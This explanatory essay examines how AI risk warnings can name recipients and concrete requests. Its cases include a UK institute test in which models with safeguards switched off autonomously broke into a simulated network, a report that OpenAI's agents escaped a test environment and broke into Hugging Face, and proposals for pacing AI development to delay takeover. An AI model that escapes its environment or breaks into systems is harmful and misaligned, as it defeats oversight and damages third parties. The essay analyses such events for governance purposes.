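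Even the full survey is of little use to someone who runs a computer network. It covers categories of risk, and its most specific finding about where harm might occur is that information, finance and national security are the most vulnerable sectors. A hospital or a bank cannot tell from it which model to worry about, or whether to do anything this year. The estimates also predate the models of 2026, so they don't reflect what those models can do.

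### The UK institute's network attack

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a warning titled *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes attacks by named models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network was the hardest the institute had built. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

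The institute also described the test conditions. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error initially gave the models more access than the testers had intended. The institute disclosed this error even though doing so made the result less alarming. Mileti and Sorensen would also have approved of the opening, which explains what is new since the institute's report in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

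GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is strong evidence about that network under those conditions. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But these runs measure only how likely an attack is to succeed once it has begun. The probability that a given company will suffer a break-in also depends on whether criminals can get a comparable model without working safeguards, whether they choose that company, and whether anyone there notices them. Thesis9 points out that the test does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

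Those conditions are easily lost in retelling, as the survey's definition was. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run but not the conditions, although the summary beneath it mentions that the safeguards were off. A warner who expects journalists to copy one sentence would do well to put the main condition in the same sentence as the result.

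The report is most obviously useful for checking assumptions. Many firms assume that breaking into a well-protected network takes a skilled team and a lot of money, and a security manager can now see that this is no longer true of at least one such network. OpenAI and its regulators can see how much depends on the safeguards that the institute switched off. The NCSC drew a wider conclusion in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a companion warning to all organisations. According to Constantin, it wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. A firm would still have to work out whether its network is more like Zero Energy or the weaker one from April.

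Suppose a firm estimates a 5% chance this year of an attack by someone with a comparable model. Before reading the report, its security manager thought such an attack would have a 10% chance of success, so the probability of a break-in was 0.5%. After reading it, the manager raises the chance of success to 80%, which raises the probability of a break-in to 4%. A break-in would cost $10 million, and round-the-clock monitoring would cost $100,000 a year. If monitoring averted half of the loss, it would be worth buying when the probability of a break-in was above 2%. The report would therefore change the firm's decision even though it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

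If monitoring averted only a fifth of the loss, however, the threshold would be 5% and the firm should not pay for it. The report doesn't show which figure is closer, because nobody was monitoring Zero Energy. The institute would have to repeat the test with defenders at work to find out.

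## Naming who must act

A request to repeat the institute's test has an obvious recipient, because the institute built the network and ran the attacks. Many AI warnings don't have one. When a warner writes that "society" or "the industry" must act, thousands of people able to act may read it, and each can reasonably assume the job is someone else's. Psychologists have studied this reaction since the 1960s. Accident investigators and coroners try to prevent it by addressing each request to a named recipient and publishing the reply. Naming the recipient isn't always enough, though. In the 2026 argument over slowing AI, everyone knew who the parties were, but they mostly pointed to one another as the ones who should act.

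### Why a shared request goes unanswered

Say five engineers receive a message that a customer's AI agent is deleting files. Each sees the other four names on it and knows that one reply would be enough and that a colleague may already be writing it. If nobody replies, all five will share the blame, while replying would take one of them a whole afternoon. So each waits, and the customer hears nothing. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act too.

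Groups can also discourage action because people take their neighbours' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or fear looking foolish over a false alarm. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, removed most of these effects by keeping their participants apart. Each participant, a New York University student, sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the difficulties of college life. The other voices were recordings. One speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, asked for help and seemed to choke. Some participants thought they were the only listener, while others thought one or four other people were listening too.

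| Possible helpers, as the participant believed | Sought help before the seizure ended | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 85% | 52 seconds |
| Two | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Five | 31% | 166 seconds |

Within six minutes, everyone who thought they were the only listener had reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening had. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. In terms of the Warning-Response Model, they had received the message and believed it, but had not decided whether it was up to them to act.

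Darley and Latané had in mind the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which newspapers said 38 neighbours had watched without helping. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found no evidence for that story. The experimental result has held up better. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 comparisons covering more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others moderately reduced helping, though less so in dangerous emergencies. But *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that somebody stepped in about nine times in ten, and more often when more people were present.

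The two findings are compatible because having more bystanders can make up for each one being less likely to help. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 84%, almost the same as for one person who thinks they are the only bystander.

E-mail shows a similar pattern. In *Private E-mail Requests and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, Barron and Yechiam (2002) e-mailed people at the Technion, an Israeli university, under an invented name to ask whether it had a biology faculty. Some recipients saw only their own address on the message and others saw five. About 64% of those addressed alone replied and about a third gave a very helpful answer, compared with 50% and 16% of those addressed in a group. In *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) also found that students were less likely to help with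 a library search if many others appeared to have received the same request, though the decline was not proportional to the number of others.

By the same calculation, a sender who writes to five people at once has about a 97% chance of getting at least one reply. Writing to many people may therefore work well for someone who needs only one volunteer, such as a researcher hoping that any journalist will look at a test result.

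The arithmetic reverses when everyone has to act. If five companies must all delay a release and each is 85% likely to agree, the chance that they all do is 44%. At 31% each, it is 0.3%. A warner who needs one particular office to act, such as the only agency that can license a product, gains nothing by warning others too and may lose some of that office's attention. Most of the consequential requests in AI need either every recipient or one particular office to act. In the experiments, individuals did small favours for strangers, so the percentages don't transfer to companies with lawyers and job descriptions, but a company can also see a list of recipients and wait for another to go first.

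### A name, a request and a reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Each recommendation names a recipient, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, a railway or a carmaker, and states what the recipient should do. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt them in full, in part or not at all, with reasons for any refusal. The board asks other recipients to answer in the same time, but they have no general duty to do so.

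Staff then classify the answer and publish the classification. "Open, acceptable response" means the recipient has a satisfactory plan but hasn't finished carrying it out, and "Closed, acceptable action" means it has finished. Other labels cover an alternative that achieves the same purpose, an unacceptable response and no response. The board therefore records promised changes separately from completed ones, which few people who follow AI commitments do.

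According to the NTSB, recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of the roughly 15,000 recommendations it has made since 1967. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce them, but naming the recipient is only one possible reason for it. The board has strong technical credibility, and it writes after an accident, when the harm is beyond dispute. It may also avoid recommending things nobody would accept. Some recommendations were carried out only after very long delays. The board began recommending automatic train control after a 1969 collision in Darien, Connecticut. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

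In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions they weren't designed for. Five replied that they were working on it. By February 2020 Tesla had not formally replied, and the board's chairman announced how many days it had been. If the board had written to "the car industry" instead, the five cooperative replies might have been taken as the industry's answer, and Tesla's failure to reply would have been hard to notice.

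Coroners in England and Wales have a stronger power to demand an answer. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to a person or organisation the coroner believes may have the power to act. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, either setting out the action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explaining why it proposes no action. These prevention of future deaths reports have gone to hospitals, ministers, prisons and private companies. Because the coroner describes the concern and leaves the remedy to the recipient, the procedure fits Proctor's minimum (a distinct decision for somebody) better than Gaub's demand for a solution.

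A legal duty to reply does not guarantee that the public can read the reply. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 of these reports from England and Wales. Of the 1,245 replies expected, 630 (51%) were missing from the official website, though some recipients may have sent replies that were never published there. A reply may also describe a new policy that hospital staff never follow, and the coroner has no power to check whether they do. The 49% publication rate and the NTSB's 80% therefore measure different things, and comparing them does not show which system works better.

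An AI tester could borrow the useful parts of both without any new law. It could send each finding to a named officer at the developer, ask for a written answer by a set date, publish the answer or report that none came, and later record separately whether the developer made the change. This works when the recipient can act alone. The argument that began in the summer of 2026 was about an action no single company could take.

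### The request to pace the frontier

In June 2026, two leading developers gave different accounts of who should control the speed of AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. The next day, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, and promised to work with others towards that option (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

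On July 28, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that development could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which means slowing it enough for safety work to keep up.

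The website lists 1,171 signatories, but press reports counted more than 1,200. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. But the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

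OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented beneath the statement that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

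On September 3, five state legislators made almost the same suggestion. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier AI laboratories to immediately establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outsiders could verify. The legislators had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, so they had more experience than most in compelling companies by law. They still appealed to the companies directly because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they added that the framework would not replace legislation.

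In his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. The next step was for companies in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because antitrust law made some forms of coordination difficult. It forbids certain agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and a promise by rivals to release new products more slowly could look like one.

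Amodei therefore wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that officials would only have to permit the talks, not join them. The European Commission had no equivalent to grant because it had abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and nobody had asked it for one. Altman agreed within a day to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right.

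### The answers

On September 13, President Donald Trump called the warnings exaggerated, blamed unspecified "negative forces", and said that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also opposed a moratorium and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, another administration official, also wanted the private sector to run any slowdown (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026).

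The next day Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". But House Democrats met to discuss a stronger response, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Altoona Mirror's *Congress not rushing AI regulation* (2026). Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, ruled out a moratorium but said in an interview that the federal government needed a much bigger role.

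Sacks was right that a company needs no permission to delay its own model, and Altman had said that the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause training. But an agreement with rivals is legally different. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit does not prove that the alleged agreement was illegal, but the companies' general counsel would have to take the risk seriously.

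On September 29, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was still considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

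### What naming an addressee achieved

The exchange produced a clear refusal. Before September, a company could say it was waiting for Washington, and officials there could say they were studying the matter. Afterwards, anyone could quote the president and the Speaker on who should deal with the problem, and voters or members of Congress who disagreed knew whom to press. By Proctor's test, this is a modest success, because a decision-maker received the warning and made a choice.

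Trump, speaking at a golf tournament, rejected a slowdown. The July signatories had asked for something smaller, which was help developing tools that might one day make a slowdown possible. Somebody could oppose a slowdown and still support that request, so his remarks were a less complete refusal than they seemed. The signatories had addressed the request to "the U.S. government", which includes a president, two houses of Congress and hundreds of agencies, any of which could leave it to the others. Because they named no office that would have to accept or decline, the closest they got to an answer was Trump's response to the larger proposal.

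The exchange also showed that nobody had accepted responsibility for a joint, verified slowdown. The companies said that they could not slow down together without the government, and the government's leaders said that slowing down was up to the companies. Diffusion of responsibility explains only part of this. In the intercom experiment, any one student could easily have fetched help, so telling one of them "it's up to you" would probably have been enough. Telling one AI company the same thing would not be enough, because its rivals could carry on.

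It is harder to say what the naming changed in practice. On the scale of results used for Mill Street, the accord is a promise. Anthropic's work with evaluators is a changed decision, but Amodei announced it in the same essay in which he asked others to act, so it is weak evidence that being asked changes what a company does. Altman's quick promise to match it is better evidence, since a rival's public commitment had made OpenAI's position conspicuous. However, each company can admit evaluators on its own.

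### Authority, ability and incentive

A warner can avoid some of this confusion by checking whether an addressee has the authority, ability, and incentive to act. Authority is the legal right to make the decision, ability is the knowledge and means to carry it out, and incentive is a reason to want to. In 2026, each of the main possible addressees lacked at least one of these.

| Addressee | Authority | Ability | Incentive |
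|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company | Can delay its own models | Has the models, the staff and the test results | Loses business if rivals continue, but may be liable for damage |
| Several companies together | May break antitrust law by agreeing on pace | Could write a common standard and let outsiders check it | Could all gain from a joint delay if they trusted one another |
| President and agencies | Can restrict some models and negotiate with China | Depend on the companies for much of what they know | President wants to stay ahead of China |
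| Congress | Can rewrite antitrust law and set penalties | Can compel evidence, but usually works slowly | Speaker fears that regulation would help China |

In the two months before the July statement, the administration had already used its authority to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and to make OpenAI delay the full release of another, as Nolan describes. But it had no way to verify that every developer had slowed down. Sacks also conceded to the companies that "I don't see what you see in the lab". He was frank about a difficulty regulators face, but that difficulty is a poor reason to leave the decision to the companies he was supposed to be advising the president about.

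Naming an addressee does not give them the authority, ability or incentive to act. It may slightly strengthen an incentive through embarrassment, as the NTSB tried to do with Tesla, but it cannot give a company immunity from a lawsuit or persuade a president that China matters less. If the addressee lacks authority, the warner should write to whoever can grant it. An addressee who lacks ability needs expertise or money, and one who lacks an incentive needs a law, a liability rule or a customer who will leave. The warning should therefore sometimes go to someone who can provide what the obvious recipient lacks.

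### Whom to ask first

The case for starting with government is that AI companies compete, and only a government can bind every company within its borders, including those that would never sign a pact. Only governments can negotiate with China about Chinese developers. Governments can also impose penalties. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect because the state can punish a bank that ignores them. A company that writes its own limits can relax them when they become expensive, and Karpf observes that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation.

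An agreement on safety could also shield the companies that make it from competition, since established developers might set a standard that new competitors couldn't afford to meet. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Someone who doubts that it is a ruse could still want somebody other than the companies to decide what they may discuss.

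Speed is the main argument for starting with the companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions with Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* creature who takes a day to say hello. In his September essay, he estimated that AI swarms capable of taking over the internet were six to 12 months away, and few legislatures finish a major law in that time. The companies also know which training runs are worrying and have the engineers who could stop them. After September 13, a warner who insisted on federal action first would also have been waiting for people who had just declined.

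Neither order suits every request. A company can admit evaluators, postpone a release or publish its test results without anyone's consent, so a warner loses nothing by asking for these at once. Schulman and the state legislators had the stronger argument on this point. A binding limit on all companies is a matter for Congress, however long it takes. A joint slowdown falls between the two and is the hard case, because the companies want permission that they cannot give themselves.

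It would help here to name a specific body, such as the Justice Department, rather than "the U.S. government". The department already lets companies describe a proposed agreement and ask whether it would challenge them. The companies could submit a draft pacing agreement and publish it with the reply. A favourable reply would state only the department's own intentions, so consumers could still sue. Full protection would probably require legislation. Saunders notes that Congress had already written an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted, but that the bill due for a House vote that week was about who pays for the electrical equipment that data centres need.

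That electricity bill contains a procedure that would suit the antitrust question. It would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of new infrastructure, and to decide within two years. They could reject the idea, but they would have to explain why in writing. Congress could require the Justice Department to answer a proposed safety agreement on similar terms, but on a much shorter timetable. The companies could then revise the agreement to meet any objections.

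## Stating what should be done

Somebody would have to write a safety agreement before the Justice Department could say whether it would challenge it. Many AI warnings propose nothing that specific. They describe a danger and name the people who ought to deal with it, but leave those people to decide how. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how much this omission matters, mostly with messages about health.

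### The tetanus experiment

Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, tried to persuade university students to get tetanus shots. They separately varied how frightening the message was and how specific its advice was. Some students read only a general recommendation to get a shot. Others also received a plan, with a campus map marking the health centre, the hours when it gave shots, and a suggestion to find a convenient time in their week.

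Students who read the more frightening message had a more favourable view of inoculation and expressed stronger intentions to get a shot, but they were no more likely to go for one. Students who received the plan were significantly more likely to go, whichever message they had read. They presumably already knew where their health centre was, so the plan may have helped mainly by getting them to choose a time.

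Leventhal and colleagues found that people needed some fear as well as a plan before they would act, but that more fear had no further effect. Popular accounts of the study usually give rates of 28% with the plan and 3% without it, as evidence that a map gets people to act and fear doesn't. The groups were small, so the difference between those rates is only a handful of students.

The frightening message changed attitudes and intentions more, so a survey on the afternoon of the experiment would have made it look better. Campaigners who judge an AI warning by an opinion poll could make the same mistake.

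### Fear and efficacy

Later experiments with frightening messages gave mixed results. Boster's *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* describes the view that fear interacts with other variables, so a very frightening message works better than a mild one in some cases and worse in others. In 1992 Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why the effect varies.

Suppose a hospital manager reads that criminals could use a new AI model to shut down the hospital's computers. In Witte's model, the manager first judges the threat, and stops reading if it seems trivial or unlikely to reach the hospital. If it seems serious, the manager becomes afraid and looks for something to do about it. Suppose the warning recommends disconnecting one old server and explains why that would keep attackers out. A manager who has an engineer free to do this has high self-efficacy, one who accepts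 the explanation has high response efficacy, and one with both deals with the danger.

A manager who has no engineer, or who thinks the attackers will get in anyway, sees no way to reduce the danger and tries to feel less afraid instead, usually by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warner is exaggerating. A more frightening warning will therefore probably make readers act sooner if they can do something about the danger, but deny it more strongly if they feel helpless.

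In the cost-loss rule, response efficacy is the reader's estimate of e, the fraction of the loss that the action averts. The rule has no term for self-efficacy because it assumes that anyone who should act is able to.

The largest pooled analysis of fear appeals covers 127 articles and 27,372 people. Frightening messages raised scores on a combined index of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of just under 0.3 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had seen such a message would score higher than one who hadn't about 58% of the time. Messages worked better when they included statements about efficacy, and the researchers found no sign that fear generally backfires.

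Critics of this literature, including Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), object that most of the studies did not measure behaviour. When Peters and his colleagues restricted their analysis to experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then recorded behaviour, only a handful remained. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The choice of measure matters. In the tetanus experiment, for example, the frightening message would have counted as a success on a combined index, even though the extra fear did not lead more people to go to the health centre.

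Nobody has run such an experiment on AI executives, and a company can dismiss a warning for reasons other than fear, such as the money it would lose by heeding it. But a minister who hears that AI may end civilisation, but not what a ministry could do about it, is in roughly the same position as the manager without an engineer.

### When, where and how

The tetanus plan resembles what psychologists now call an implementation intention, a decision to do a particular thing at a particular time and place. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of about 0.65 of a standard deviation, more than twice the figure for fear appeals. The effect in practice is probably smaller, because many of the tests were small laboratory studies of students and journals publish successes more readily than failures. In a larger workplace trial by Milkman and colleagues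 (2011), a prompt to write down a date and time for a flu shot raised vaccination from 33% to about 37%. That gain is much smaller than the one in the tetanus study, but adding two blank lines to a letter costs almost nothing.

Sutton, Fischer and Wood tested guidance in tornado warnings, where people have only minutes to act. Readers who saw advice on how to protect themselves felt more able to follow it and more confident that it would work. Like most experiments on emergency messages, this one measured perceptions, so it is better evidence that guidance changes those perceptions than that it saves lives.

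An institution needs a different plan from a student, who has to find a time and a place. An agency has to identify a legal power it can use, an official who will sign the order, and a way to check that companies have obeyed. Requests about AI vary widely in how much of this they include.

### "Pause for six months" and "act now"

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. They wanted the labs and outside experts to write shared safety rules during that time, and they wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs would not stop.

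The request therefore had an actor, an action, a duration and a fallback, but no pause followed. Google released a rival to GPT-4 before the end of the year. Elon Musk, who had signed, started a new AI company within months.

The signatories asked for a publicly verifiable pause but did not say who would verify it. They also did not define a measure for "more powerful than GPT-4", and since OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training details secret, a rival could not have worked out whether its own half-trained model exceeded that threshold. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company could continue its existing plans without obviously defying the request. Response efficacy was also low, because a lab that paused alone would have lost ground to labs that kept training.

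Because the letter was precise, anyone can at least tell that the labs did not do what it asked. That would be impossible to tell if it had only asked them to be careful.

Economists took the opposite course in July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement, signed by more than 200 economists, that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories include 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement's second point, quoted in Forbes (2026), is that large-scale job losses are a risk and major gains in living standards an opportunity. According to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the signatories ask economists, policymakers and the heads of technology companies to start studying AI's economic effects immediately, and to build "the incentives, guardrails,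 and institutions" that would steer it towards benefiting society.

The demand for urgent action names few actions, but half of it is usable. Economists can study the subject, and a research council can fund them. Most of the signatories are economists, so they were partly calling on themselves to act. The other half, building incentives, is too vague to guide policy, because a finance minister could claim to be doing it by either raising or cutting taxes on AI companies.

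The economists had a reason to be vague. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the statement does not claim to have answers, and quotes Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, who said that "we are driving in the fog". But some policies would help in almost any economic future. A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had suggested that governments collect much better statistics on the jobs that AI displaces. He also listed wage insurance, which pays workers part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He conceded that the right mix would depend on the kind of job losses AI caused. Even so, these proposals are specific enough, unlike "guardrails", for a labour ministry to estimate the cost of wage insurance and ask its statisticians for a new survey.

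### Testing models and blocking releases

In the same essay, Amodei proposes a safety law that would regulate advanced AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) published an accompanying legislative framework, much of which congressional staff could copy into a bill.

The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about a critical safety incident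 within 15 days of discovering it. Each would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator could publish disagreements with the company.

The proposed power to block a release is less complete. Anthropic lists several options and calls the regulator only "the Agency", so Congress would have to choose an office or create one. In one version, the agency could act if a developer had skipped its reports, hired an unsuitable evaluator or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator had found a "significant" risk of catastrophe, which Anthropic does not quantify, but it could not act on its own view of the danger. This limit would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials. It would also make the choice of evaluator very important, so Anthropic suggests that the government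 might rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Officials might also learn that a model was dangerous only after the public had it, because the agency would work from the other reports and from a system card that the developer would publish when it deployed the model. They could then fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict the model already in use. To be sure the agency could stop a first release, Congress would have to require the tests to be finished before the model was released.

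Even with these gaps, the framework gives legislators an alternative to the proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release. It also found that policymakers would have to create much of what OpenAI's regime depends on, including the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models.

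Amodei gives the best argument against being too specific. Drawing on Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, he reports that with a fixed list of requirements, unimportant items can easily take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy, but Congress seldom revisits a law quickly. Anthropic proposes that the agency review at least annually which developers the law covers, and keep its technical guidance current. This seems sensible, because the law can specify the duty to test and the reporting date exactly from the start while officials revise the tests.

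In November, Amodei extended the proposal to models that a company uses only internally. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and the government could block those steps as well as commercial releases. That would partly fix the timing.

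None of this is law. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Stanton reports that American AI legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November, although Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. A detailed proposal cannot create a majority, but if a majority forms in January, its staff will have something to amend.

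### Slowing down by a stated amount

Requests to slow AI development were much further from becoming law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" means or how to do it. He expects politicians to want a slowdown soon anyway, and thinks they will use a blunt method, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, if nobody has prepared a good one by then.

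Leicht divides the options into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and thinks lasting pacing would combine all three in sequence. The orders in this table illustrate how an official might write each one.

| Kind of pacing | A possible order | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Use no more than 15% of your computing power to make models more capable | What the company's chips are doing |
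| Safety gate | Do not begin the next training run until your security has passed this test | Whether the test was sound and the company passed |
| Speed limit | Do not improve your best model by more than this amount in six months | How capable each new model is |

The distinction also separates people who want different things. Leicht notes that someone could oppose most safety requirements and still want slower progress, to give people who defend computer networks time to catch up. That person could vote for the first order and against the second.

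The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the July 2026 statement by AI employees, offers four options with example numbers. The bluntest is a temporary pause, in which companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could partly get around the pause by stockpiling training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

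Under a looser version, at least 70% of computing power would go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that improves capabilities, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. This would discourage them from using that share to build better models, since rivals could read their discoveries. But companies might also keep their most valuable code out of the experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start with a safety share of around 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

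The third option is to let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Amodei's November principles include a similar waiting period. He proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that Anthropic's wait could grow over time. People who say they favour "pacing" therefore want waits ranging from two weeks to nine months. Once they name a number, an official can ask each of them what the extra time would achieve.

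The last option is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. The AI Futures Project prefers this option in principle, because a company could go faster whenever it became safer. It also admits that the limit is vastly higher than the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American regulators allow for aircraft. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%. The assessors would also need to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, which nobody has shown they can do. A hostile government could use their estimates to punish one company, whereas a limit on computing power would apply equally to all.

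By November the group had settled on a simpler first step. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job their chips run, classify it, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. Capping that share at 15% would cut it by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent a takeover by AI, and want governments to use it to prepare more durable measures.

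A regulator could ask for the disclosures before anyone agreed on a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every pacing proposal depends on them, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. That applies even to a waiting period, though its terms don't refer to computing power. The weak point is classifying the work that the chips are used for. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of work that makes models more capable, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would look for every loophole in a loose one.

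A request can be useful without numbers. IFP, a Washington think tank, answered the July statement with 23 recommendations. One is for the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. An official on the American delegation could put that on the agenda for the next meeting.

### Turning a prohibition into rules

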